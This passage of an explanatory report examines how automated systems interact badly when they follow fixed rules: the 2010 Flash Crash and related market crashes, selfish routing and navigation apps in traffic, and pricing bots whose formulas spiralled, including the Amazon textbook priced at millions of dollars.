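Individual shares were hit harder, and some kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved so far, and some firms then stayed out of the market. Meanwhile, the falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level. These orders met stub quotes, token bids and asks that traders place very far from the market price because they never expect to trade at them. Some shares in well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for 100,000 dollars. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its price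 before the drop.

### A rule tied to trading volume

Selling a fixed share of trading volume is usually cautious, because the program sells more when the market is busy and can normally absorb more, and less when it is quiet. But the program's own sales count towards the volume, and so does every later trade in the same contracts.

Suppose that other traders exchange $B$ contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and that each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times, counting the program's own sale, before somebody keeps it. If all this happens within a minute, the volume $V$ follows

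$$V_t = B + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}$$

The loop gain is $0.09m$, where $m$ is the number of times each contract changes hands. If the gain is below 1, volume settles at $B/(1-0.09m)$. With $B$ at 10,000 and buyers who all keep what they buy ($m=1$), volume settles at about 11,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells about 990 of them. If each contract changes hands six times, volume settles at about 21,700 and the program sells about 1,960 a minute. It would then sell 75,000 contracts in 38 minutes instead of 76, even though the extra trades bring in no new buyers. If each contract changes hands more than eleven times, volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

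Albert Kyle, an economist who helped analyse the trading records, describes the same mechanism in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He says the hot-potato trading made the program sell faster and so probably increased its effect on the price. The programs on both sides of this loop worked as intended, with one selling 9 per cent of volume and the others keeping their holdings small.

### What the fastest traders did

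In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied how different kinds of trader behaved, using the exchange's confidential records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. No official label shows who is a market maker in the E-mini, so they sorted accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, it traded at least ten contracts on some day, ended its days with a net position averaging no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and stayed close to its closing position throughout the day. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers, about 189 of which were active on an average day. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May, however they traded that day.

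The 16 accounts made up about 34 per cent of trading volume on the three earlier days. They were good at anticipating very small price movements. Just before the best asking price rose, they accounted for 58 per cent of the volume bought by traders who accepted a waiting offer, up from their usual 34 per cent. Once the price had risen, that share dropped to 15 per cent, and they supplied more of the waiting offers that others accepted. At least over a few seconds, these accounts tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, whereas an ordinary market maker buys as the price falls.

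Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether this pattern changed during the crash. For every second, they related the change in each group's holdings to the price changes in that second and the 20 before it, and they allowed the relationship to differ between 2:32 and the pause. For the High Frequency Traders, the relationship with only one of these price changes differed by a statistically significant amount, about what chance would produce with so many comparisons. For the Market Makers, the relationship did change.

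The High Frequency Traders also kept the same limits on their holdings, and as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, and most of these went to traders who were probably arbitraging between the E-mini and shares. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders made the fall steeper by selling about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier. Kyle concludes that their inventories were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

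This result doesn't rule out learning by the fast programs. A program that adjusts its weights slowly would show the same pattern over thirteen minutes as one with fixed rules, and engineers may have changed settings from one day to the next. The test also combines 16 accounts, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. The records contain only completed trades, so they don't show whether a firm withdrew its bids, which is how an order book becomes thin.

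The Market Makers' changed trading pattern is equally weak evidence that they did learn. A program with a fixed instruction to stop bidding when prices move too fast will trade quite differently in a crash, and so will a nervous person. The study supports a narrower but more relevant claim, that one can explain what the fastest traders did during the crash without supposing that they changed their policies in the course of it. They made the fall steeper by trading as they had on three ordinary days, in a market that now had too few buyers.

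### Was the big sale to blame?

The sale of 75,000 contracts is an obvious possible cause of the crash. It made up less than 2 per cent of the day's trading, since the volume figures that Kirilenko and colleagues give imply that more than 4.7 million contracts changed hands on 6 May. That share understates the harm it did, because the sale lasted only about twenty minutes and came when few bids were left.

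A better objection comes from Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, which points out that the program sold only 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the other 40,000 while it was recovering. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the regulators also described a firm, evidently the same one, that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. If the sale ended then, the program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause and roughly 7,000 a minute after it. So the volume rule sped up the sale, but the price was rising when the program sold fastest. The rate of selling cannot explain the crash by itself, and the number of people willing to buy must have mattered at least as much.

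Nanex, a company that sells market data, went further and argued that the seller's program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which puts much less pressure on a price than submitting orders that trade at once. Other evidence contradicts this. Themis Trading cites the regulators' finding that the seller initiated the trades for 18,000 of the first 35,000 contracts. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers who obtained the seller's trading data, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once.

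Menkveld and Yueshen offer a different explanation, that arbitrage between markets failed. Normally, arbitrageurs would have bought the falling E-mini and sold SPY, so a large seller of E-minis would in effect have reached buyers in both markets. If that link fails, the seller reaches only the buyers in the E-mini market, as Menkveld explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017). He and Yueshen found that seconds before the crash, prices for the same thing began to differ abnormally, both between the E-mini and SPY and between exchanges for the 31 shares that crashed most heavily. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash, according to Yueshen's INSEAD Knowledge article *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*.

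The gap between the two markets then widened until anyone could have bought the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Arbitrageurs can profit from such a gap by buying in one market and selling in the other, so it normally closes almost immediately. Yueshen estimates that the large seller, whose program supposedly caused the crash, lost between 98.6 and 229.8 million dollars by selling at such poor prices.

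The stock market offers some support. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, measured how widely each security's trading was spread across exchanges and found that this helped to explain which prices moved most. But a crash can also cause price gaps between markets, because arbitrageurs stop trading when they no longer trust their price data or have reached their own limits. Prices that separate a few seconds early are consistent with either order of events, and Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, call their own evidence "suggestive".

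A third explanation involves fraud. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with manipulating the E-mini by spoofing. A spoofer places large orders without intending to trade, so that others see heavy selling or buying in the order book and react, then cancels the orders before anyone can accept them. Shortly before the crash, Sarao's software had about $200 million of sell orders in the book and replaced or modified them 19,000 times. The CFTC held him at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance.

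If spoofing contributed to the crash, then the crash was less purely an accident among programs used in good faith, because one of them was used to deceive the others. But spoofing seems unlikely to have been the main cause. Sarao had been using such methods since 2009, and the market had not collapsed on other days. His orders could do harm only because other programs treated the orders in the order book as genuine, which was part of how the programs interacted every day.

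These explanations are compatible, since a large sale, false orders, a thin order book and a broken link between markets could all have contributed. In *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day after the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Historical records can't show what would have happened on 6 May if any one of these factors had been absent.

### Crashing a simulated market

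Researchers can rerun the same afternoon in a simulation as often as they like, changing one thing at a time. In 2012 Paddrik and colleagues built a model of the E-mini with traders based on the groups that Kirilenko and colleagues had identified. The model's traders are what economists call zero-intelligence, meaning they neither forecast nor adapt.

Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, rebuilt this model with small changes. At full scale it has 6,500 small traders, 2,500 long-term buyers and sellers, 1,600 opportunistic traders, 320 market makers and 16 high-frequency traders. Each acts at random moments, on average every two hours for a small trader and every 0.35 seconds for a high-frequency one. The market makers and high-frequency traders have fixed limits on their holdings. A distressed seller then arrives and places market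 orders of up to 9 per cent of the last minute's volume. In the run described in the paper, the bids dwindled for about half an hour until there were almost none. The price then collapsed and recovered once the seller had finished.

They also varied the seller's behaviour, trying 77 combinations of order size and average time between orders, with 100 runs of each. They counted a fall of 5 per cent within five minutes as a flash crash. Larger orders and shorter intervals made crashes more likely. For each interval, crashes almost never happened below a critical order size.

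The number of sellers matters for the same reason. In this model, two sellers who each place an order every 20 seconds have exactly the same effect as one who places an order of the same size every 10 seconds. Two funds could therefore test the same program separately, find it safe, and then crash the market by using it on the same afternoon.

This is good evidence that a market whose traders follow fixed rules can crash and recover without any adaptation. It is weaker evidence about what caused the 2010 crash, because the modellers based the traders on records from that day and, not knowing the real seller's interval between orders, chose one at which crashes occur. The model also doesn't reproduce the long period of nervous trading that followed the real crash, because the simulated traders have no mechanism for staying nervous.

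*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to an experiment on high-frequency trading itself. Its model has 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones. The researchers ran it 50 times, each time for 1,200 trading sessions representing about a minute each, and saw an average of 8.8 flash crashes per run. When they removed the fast traders, there were none.

Each fast trader in the model becomes active only if the last price change exceeded its own threshold, and it then buys or sells with equal probability. Buy and sell orders roughly balance when many traders are active, but few are active when prices have been calm, and a small group is more likely to lean heavily to one side by chance. The chance that all of them sell is one in sixteen with four active traders and about one in a million with twenty. Fast traders also accept the best waiting offers and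 leave a wide gap between bids and asks, so a chance run of sell orders can move the price a long way. This large movement then activates many more fast traders, whose orders are more evenly balanced, and the price recovers.

The slow traders in this model adapt by comparing, after each session, what they would have earned by following the trend and by betting on a return to the asset's underlying value. They are then more likely to use whichever strategy did better. Jacob Leal and colleagues say this switching produces one of the three ingredients of their crashes, a concentration of slow traders among the buyers. The adaptation is very limited, since the choice depends only on the latest profits. Still, the model can't show that crashes happen without adaptation. The researchers' comparison removes the fast traders but keeps the switching, so it shows only that switching alone was not enough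 to cause crashes.

### When the lender's program sells

The seller of 2010 chose to sell. Traders who have borrowed money may have no choice, and Paulin and colleagues extended their model to cover them. A fund in the extended model has capital $C$ and a portfolio worth $P$, and its leverage is

$$\lambda = \frac{P}{C} - 1$$

A fund that has 1 million dollars of its own and borrows 4 million has leverage of $\lambda = 4$. If its investments lose 5 per cent, the portfolio is worth 4.75 million. The debt is unchanged, so the fund's own capital shrinks to 0.75 million and its leverage rises to 5.3. If the lender demands a return to 4, the fund has to sell 1 million dollars' worth of assets, which reduces the portfolio to 3.75 million. A 5 per cent fall in price has forced it to sell about a fifth of what it owns, which lowers the price further and affects every other fund with the same investments.

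In the model, a fund in this position sells across all its holdings, following the 9 per cent rule, until its leverage returns to its starting level. A crash in one asset can therefore start crashes in others that nobody otherwise had reason to sell. Paulin and colleagues found that more overlap between the funds' portfolios made the system more stable in some circumstances, although overlap usually seems dangerous.

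Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers trade with many times their own money. When a customer's collateral becomes too small, the exchange's program automatically takes over the position and closes it, at any hour. On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Within about a day, crypto exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions, the largest total on record at the time. That figure is the size of the positions, and traders lost less than that. Some exchanges had too few buyers to absorb the forced sales, so their programs also closed profitable positions held by customers on the other side of the trade.

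USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere, which recalls the broken link of 2010. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the prices in its own order book, so people who had pledged the token lost their positions because of a price drop largely confined to that exchange.

The liquidation programs applied the same rule that day as on any other, so their part in the crash can be explained without learning. But the first wave of selling was a response to real news, and people had decided how much to borrow. It is harder to establish how much the programs deepened the fall than it is for the E-mini, because no single record covers all the exchanges.

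### Do trading halts help?

The five-second pause on 6 May is the best-known success of a trading halt. CME's safeguard, Stop Logic, pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points at once. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction that sets a single starting price from all the orders collected.

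The five-second pause could not have affected the volume rule much, because it removed at most about a twelfth of a minute's trading from the count. The program sold faster afterwards. If the pause helped, it probably did so by letting buy orders accumulate for the next sellers. The timing fits this explanation very well, but this is a single case, and the price might have been about to turn anyway.

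Paulin and colleagues simulated a market in which a similar five-second auction begins whenever the price falls by 1.3 per cent within one second, and flash crashes still happen. Such a halt can interrupt a collapse, but it begins after the bids have gone.

A pause in one market also leaves the others running. Many shares reached their worst prices after the E-mini had resumed, so the SEC and the exchanges introduced halts for individual shares. According to the regulators' description, reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), if a share's price changed by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every US market. The rule applied to S&P 500 companies from June 2010 and to about a thousand companies and some funds from September. Stopping all the exchanges together prevents a share's price from falling on one exchange while arbitrageurs can't trade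 on the others. But a fund's price can still diverge from the value of its shares, because either can halt while the other trades. On 24 August 2015, many exchange-traded funds fell far below the value of their holdings despite these protections.

Trading halts can encourage selling if traders expect them. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market reached both limits on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the market reached the limit. An unexpected five-second pause gives investors much less reason to sell early than a halt that lasts the rest of the day.

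Paulin and colleagues conclude that precautions may work better than intervening once a crash is spreading, because distress spreads so quickly in their model. Their results suggest selling more slowly. Other precautions would be to set a lowest acceptable price or to use a different measure of what the market can absorb. For example, if the 2010 program had sold 9 per cent of the waiting bids instead of 9 per cent of the volume, its next order at 2:45:28 would have been for fewer than 95 contracts. Each of these precautions makes the sale slower or less certain, which a fund trying to protect itself from a falling market may not want to accept.

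Crypto trading is harder to halt because the same tokens trade around the clock on many exchanges in different countries, and no authority can pause them all. If only one exchange halts, its customers cannot add to their positions or close them, while the price that determines their gains and losses keeps moving on other exchanges.

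## Why can good directions for each driver slow all of them?

Badly distributed traffic can delay drivers every weekday without anyone noticing a fault, whereas a flash crash is over within minutes. Much of the theory concerns selfish routing, in which each driver takes their own quickest route and ignores the delay this causes others. A navigation app has the same effect if it gives each user the quickest route.

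In 1952 the English transport analyst John Wardrop described a state that selfish routing can settle into, now called a Wardrop equilibrium. All the routes that people use between two places take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker, so no driver can save time by switching alone. Wardrop also described the traffic pattern that minimizes average travel time, which usually differs from the equilibrium.

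An example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 shows why. A thousand drivers can choose between a wide road that always takes one minute and a narrow road that takes $x/1000$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so all of them take it and need a full minute. If 500 drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need a minute, but the other 500 would need only half a minute. No driver has a reason to switch, because only those who stay on the narrow road benefit.

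### A free road that costs fifteen minutes

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road to a network can slow down every driver. In a common version of his paradox, 4,000 cars make the same trip each morning. One route begins with a narrow stretch, which takes as many minutes as the number of cars on it divided by 100, and ends with a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The other route begins with a wide stretch and ends with a narrow one. With 2,000 cars on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching.

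The town then builds a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. The first car to take the link needs 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow, and once all 4,000 cars use it, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody goes back.

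The stages in between look like this if the remaining cars split evenly between the old routes:

| Cars using the link | Minutes across the link | Minutes on an old route | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (for the first car) | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 (for the first car back) | 80 |

The link slightly shortens the average trip when fewer than 1,000 cars use it, and the average is shortest at 500. Above 1,000 cars, the average trip is longer than it would be without the link. Yet however many cars use the link, the drivers who take it arrive earlier than those who don't.

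Simple programs can cause this without learning. Suppose each car has a program that looks up the current travel times and picks the fastest route. The narrow stretch at the start never takes more than 40 minutes, even with every car on it, while the wide stretch always takes 45. The same is true of the second half of the trip. The route across the link is therefore the fastest whatever the other cars do, so the programs send all 4,000 cars that way on the first morning. Human commuters, or vehicles that learn their routes, might need weeks of trial and error to all settle on this route, but their trips would then take the same 80 minutes.

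Some cities have reported smoother traffic after closing a major road, and people often attribute this to Braess's paradox. But a closure can also lead people to drive less, so these reports are fairly weak evidence for the paradox.

### How much selfish routing can cost

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the smallest total that any distribution of the same cars could achieve. It is 1/0.75, or 4/3, in Pigou's example and 80/64.7, or about 1.24, in Braess's.

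Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos, in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), proved that it never exceeds 4/3 on any network, however large, if the delay on every road is linear. This means that a road $e$ carrying $x_e$ cars takes $a_e x_e + b_e$ minutes, where neither constant is negative. A shorter proof than theirs came later. Let $x_e$ be the traffic at equilibrium, $y_e$ the traffic in the best possible pattern, and $T$ and $T^*$ the two total travel times. At equilibrium every car is already on a fastest route. If the travel times stayed fixed at their equilibrium values, rearranging the cars into the best pattern could therefore not save anything:

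$$T \;\le\; \sum_e (a_e x_e + b_e)\,y_e \;=\; T^* + \sum_e a_e (x_e - y_e)\,y_e$$

Since $(x_e - y_e)\,y_e$ is never more than $x_e^2/4$, the last sum is at most $T/4$. So $T \le T^* + T/4$, which gives $T \le \tfrac{4}{3}T^*$.

The theorem assumes that the number of trips is fixed, each car is a negligible part of the traffic, and traffic has reached equilibrium. It also assumes that the delay on a road depends only on its own traffic, which excludes queues that back up through a junction. The least realistic assumption is that delay rises linearly with traffic, because it rises much faster when a road is nearly full. If the delay on Pigou's narrow road rose with the fourth power of its traffic, the price of anarchy would be about 2.15, and it would grow without limit as the power increased.

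The bound is also of little use for judging navigation apps, because it compares the equilibrium with perfect coordination, and traffic without apps is not perfectly coordinated. Badly informed drivers may do better or worse than they would at the equilibrium.

### From the freeway to the side streets

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) notes that researchers commonly model navigation apps as selfish routing. Alexandre Bayen's group at the University of California, Berkeley, has done much of this work. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues, 2017) simulated 27,500 vehicles an hour near Pasadena, where drivers could take the I-210 freeway or one of two parallel city roads. With no app users, most traffic stayed on the slow freeway while the city roads were fast. As app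 use rose, more cars left the freeway, and when about 17 per cent of drivers used apps, all three routes took the same time.

This is a Wardrop equilibrium that a minority of drivers can produce. Keimer and colleagues accept that such diversions may sometimes relieve the freeway. But the diverted cars move onto roads with traffic lights and stop signs, which handle heavy traffic less efficiently. Equal travel times alone do not show that the average trip became longer.

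The price of anarchy measures only travelers' time, so it leaves out harm to residents, who can lose even if drivers gain. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers from jammed highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until people could not get out of their driveways. A resident of a place with similar traffic told KALW (2017), a San Francisco Bay Area radio station, that she tried not to leave home after two in the afternoon. Planetizen (2018), a planning news site, published an argument that apps undo planners' efforts to gently steer drivers through the design of city streets.

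In a later simulation, navigation apps helped traffic up to a point. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (Bagabaldo, Gan, Bayen and colleagues, 2024) compared drivers who kept to a known fastest path with drivers who changed route during the trip on an app's advice. Traffic flowed best when 30 to 60 per cent of drivers followed the app. When the researchers treated congestion as an infection that spreads from road to road, the best share was 40 per cent.

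### Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison of real navigation services, in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*. They simulated the morning rush hour in three Italian cities, using trips estimated from GPS records and routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of cars following a service from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, with ten runs at each step. For the other cars, they added random errors to the fastest route to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge of the roads.

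The researchers measured route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one car used. As more cars followed a service, diversity rose by about 1 per cent at most, then began to fall once somewhere between a quarter and a half of them did. In heavy traffic, diversity was lower with all cars following a service than with none, by 12 to 14 per cent in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent in Rome.

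The effect on carbon dioxide emissions varied much more. In light traffic, the services mostly reduced emissions. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut them by 19 to 22 per cent when every car followed directions. In Florence, emissions fell most when 70 to 80 per cent of cars did so.

Results were worse in Rome. The best adoption rate there ranged from 20 per cent for Bing Maps to 70 per cent for TomTom's eco-routing, and even at the best rates emissions fell by an average of only 3.3 per cent. At higher rates, four services raised emissions above the level without any navigation, by between 0.5 per cent (TomTom's fastest routes) and 9.1 per cent (Bing Maps). Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that Rome's results were worse because the services directed cars onto major roads that were already busy, whereas in Florence they used a main road with spare capacity.

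They also ran the experiment on an artificial grid of streets. When all cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as routes became less varied, but when a second stream of cars crossed the first, emissions stopped falling at high adoption. Concentrating traffic on fewer roads therefore does harm mainly where streams of cars get in each other's way.

Navigation apps moved cars onto major roads in the Italian simulations but off the freeway in the Berkeley simulation of Pasadena. In Florence, the share of emissions from highways and other major roads rose from 18 to 36 per cent as adoption went from none to full. The results probably differ because the simulations made different assumptions about drivers without an app. The Berkeley model kept them on the freeway. In the Italian simulations, they could judge any road to be up to five times slower than it was, so many of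 them strayed onto smaller streets. Nobody knows exactly how a whole city would drive without navigation, and the estimated effect of the apps depends heavily on this assumption.

The Italian result is not a Wardrop equilibrium either. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not respond to jams in the simulation. Cars crowded onto the same roads because the services gave similar answers to similar requests. Cornacchia and colleagues think their results probably underestimate the real effect, since services and drivers would keep adapting to each other. But live traffic data could also reduce the crowding by steering later cars away from roads that are already full.

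### The case for the apps

Drivers had an incentive to choose selfish routes long before smartphones. Pigou and Wardrop wrote about people who relied on habit and local knowledge, and commuters with radio traffic reports also looked for shortcuts. An app can bring a city to a bad equilibrium faster and involve drivers who don't know the area.

Apps also save their users time, especially after an accident, when a driver without an app may join a long queue beside an empty road. A spokesperson for the navigation app Waze told KALW that the app was designed to spread cars across the road grid, and Bayen agreed that apps can have that effect. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation in Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut average travel time by 6.5 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 per cent. Google has an interest in that result, but it fits the gains that independent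 researchers found at moderate levels of use.

Many of the most striking jams have a simpler cause, an error in the map. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that drivers followed a diversion onto a single-track country road, and residents of three Perthshire villages could not leave their homes. British Columbia's transport ministry listed at least four errors in about a month, according to CTV News' *Google Maps incorrectly suggests weeks-long closure on major B.C. highway*.

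Information can also become false after someone enters it. Google Maps normally removes a driver's report of a hazard if nobody confirms it, but *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault that kept reports active for hours or even days. Drivers may then avoid a road long after the hazard is gone. Even travel times that are only minutes old can make traffic swing between two roads, as the clients swung between servers.

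Correct and current information would have prevented the jam in the Perthshire villages. It would not help in Braess's example, where the route across the link is the fastest at every level of traffic, so programs with accurate readings still choose it. Leonia is harder to classify without knowing how accurate the travel times were. Its highways really were jammed, so the detour may have been a good choice for each driver who took it.

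When many drivers share one source of information, any error in it does more harm. A false closure on a popular app diverts thousands of cars at once, whereas a misprinted paper map misleads only the people who bought it. Even a true message can divert too many cars if everyone responds alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which all the AI agents crowded onto one road as soon as researchers replaced plain travel reports with a shared warning.

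### Who takes the slower road?

The town in Braess's example could close the link, which would cut every trip from 80 minutes to 65. Leonia did something similar when it barred non-residents from many of its side streets at rush hour. A closure needs no traffic data and no cooperation from app companies, but it removes the road even at quiet times, when leaving it open would do no harm.

A toll on the link would be less drastic. To keep the number of users at 500, the toll would have to be worth 22.5 minutes to a driver, which is the time the link saves at that level of use. Every trip would then take the equivalent of 67.5 minutes, counting the toll as time, compared with 80 without the toll. Drivers would still be worse off than with no link, unless the town returned the revenue to them, which would lower the average to 64.7. Poorer drivers would also tend to end up on the old routes, because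 a flat toll is harder for them to afford.

Keimer and colleagues discuss Stockholm's congestion charge as an example of how a city can set incentives for traffic as a whole. Stockholm charges vehicles for crossing a line around the inner city instead of pricing each road, and traffic across that line fell by about a fifth when the charge began in 2006. Much of the benefit of such a charge can come from people dropping trips or moving them to another time, whereas Braess's example holds the number of trips fixed.

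Navigation companies could also vary the routes they suggest, as the METIS algorithm described in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) does by offering drivers diverse alternatives. But Cornacchia and colleagues expect little from the two or three options that apps usually show, because these tend to share the same main roads. Routes from different services overlapped by 76 per cent on average, so competition between companies may not help much either. An environmental goal for each trip is not enough, since TomTom's eco-routing lost its benefits at high adoption, much as the other services did.

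Coordinated routing accounts for everyone's travel time when choosing each driver's route. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled a central system that gave varying weight to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save significant time. Traffic maps in *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) show that, in simulations of New York, coordination relieved the central hotspots that formed under a standard shortest-path method.

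The best field evidence comes from a six-month Google trial in ten large American cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). The researchers picked about 100 frequently congested road segments in each city. On alternate days, they changed Google Maps to direct drivers around those segments when another route took a similar time. This altered the directions for fewer than 2 per cent of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the chosen segments and by about 0.35 per cent across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars. At the busiest times, the increase across all affected roads was 0.5 per cent.

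According to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), travel times fell by 0.7 per cent, and the largest gain was on highways in cities such as Los Angeles, where speeds rose by 4.6 per cent. SFGate puts the carbon dioxide saving at about 1,000 tonnes a year, while Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tonnes per city.

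These gains are small, but they came from real traffic and required very few diversions. They show that Google's ordinary directions left room for improvement, as the theory of selfish routing predicts. They don't show that the app makes traffic worse than having no app, since both versions of the trial used Google Maps. Because the trial switched between versions on alternating days, it also could not detect whether drivers slowly respond to faster roads. Bayen, who co-wrote the study, told SFGate that "you cannot be too successful", because faster roads attract more drivers until the benefit is gone.

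The diverted drivers in Google's trial probably lost little time, for the same reason that a driver loses none by moving to Pigou's wide road. Saving more time overall may require some drivers to give up more of their own. In the best arrangement of Braess's 4,000 cars, 3,500 drivers spend 67.5 minutes on the road while 500 spend 45. All of them have shorter trips than the 80 minutes at equilibrium, but each of the 3,500 could save more than 20 minutes by ignoring the instructions or switching to an app that doesn't coordinate. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that companies optimise each trip separately because they can't make drivers follow instructions or predict whether they will.

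Taking turns would be fairer. If a different 500 drivers used the link each day, each driver would get the short trip one day in eight and average 64.7 minutes. Drivers would have to know about the scheme and trust the company running it. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the rerouted drivers or their cities about the trial.

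## What happens when pricing programs answer one another?

A pricing program, often called a repricer, checks what rivals charge and sets its owner's price by a formula. Many repricers keep the same formula until the owner edits it, and when they respond to one another, the resulting prices depend on the combination of formulas. If two shops' repricers settle on high prices, the shops gain and their customers pay more, whereas drivers whose selfish routing slows a city are delayed themselves.

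### A textbook for 23 million dollars

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen kept reloading the page until he had worked out the sellers' formulas. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

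One round of this multiplies the price by a loop gain of

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

A price of 100 dollars therefore becomes $100 \times 1.268^n$ dollars after $n$ rounds. It reaches 23,698,655.93 dollars when

$$n = \frac{\ln 236{,}987}{\ln 1.268} \approx 52$$

At one round a day, that takes seven and a half weeks. The price doubles about every three days and stays below a million dollars for the first five weeks. The actual price peaked on 18 April. Someone evidently noticed, because the next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

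Either formula gives a reasonable price if the other seller's price stays fixed. If a person had listed a new copy at $40 and left it there, profnath would have asked $39.93 and bordeebook $50.82. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be the cheapest. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had none. It may have hoped that its better customer ratings would bring in an order. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin. Neither program had an upper limit on its price.

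The economists Brown and MacKay (2023) point out in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that the spiral was not an equilibrium, since either seller could have done better by asking a price that a buyer might pay. The spiral probably did little harm, because used copies were on sale throughout.

The same process can also push prices down. If both sellers had used profnath's formula, each round would have multiplied the price by about 0.9966, halving it every 204 rounds. Neither program would have stopped the price from falling below the book's cost.

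### Price wars that start again

A program that knows its costs will stop undercutting at some point. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) simulates what happens then in a market with five sellers and 1,000 buyers. The product costs 0.5 to make, and each buyer will pay up to 1. Three quarters of the buyers take the lowest price, and the rest pick a seller at random.

Each selling program looks at the current prices and computes which price would earn it the most if its rivals kept theirs. In this report's terms it is a planner, although Greenwald and Kephart call it adaptive. It never updates its model of the buyers or learns that its rivals change their prices.

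The cheapest seller gets all the bargain hunters and a fifth of the other buyers, which is 80 per cent of sales. Every other seller gets 5 per cent. Per unit sold across the market, undercutting at a price $p$ therefore earns $0.8(p - 0.5)$, while giving up the bargain hunters and charging 1 earns $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. The two are equal at $p = 0.53125$. Starting near 1, the programs undercut one another by 0.002 at a time until they get close to that price. The next program to move then earns more by charging 1, so it jumps back to that price, and others follow. The last program still charging the low price can then raise it to just under 1 and remain the cheapest, and the undercutting starts again.

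Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth. The price falls in many small steps, each a best response to the one before, and then rises in one large jump. The price does not settle because no set of fixed prices is an equilibrium in this market.

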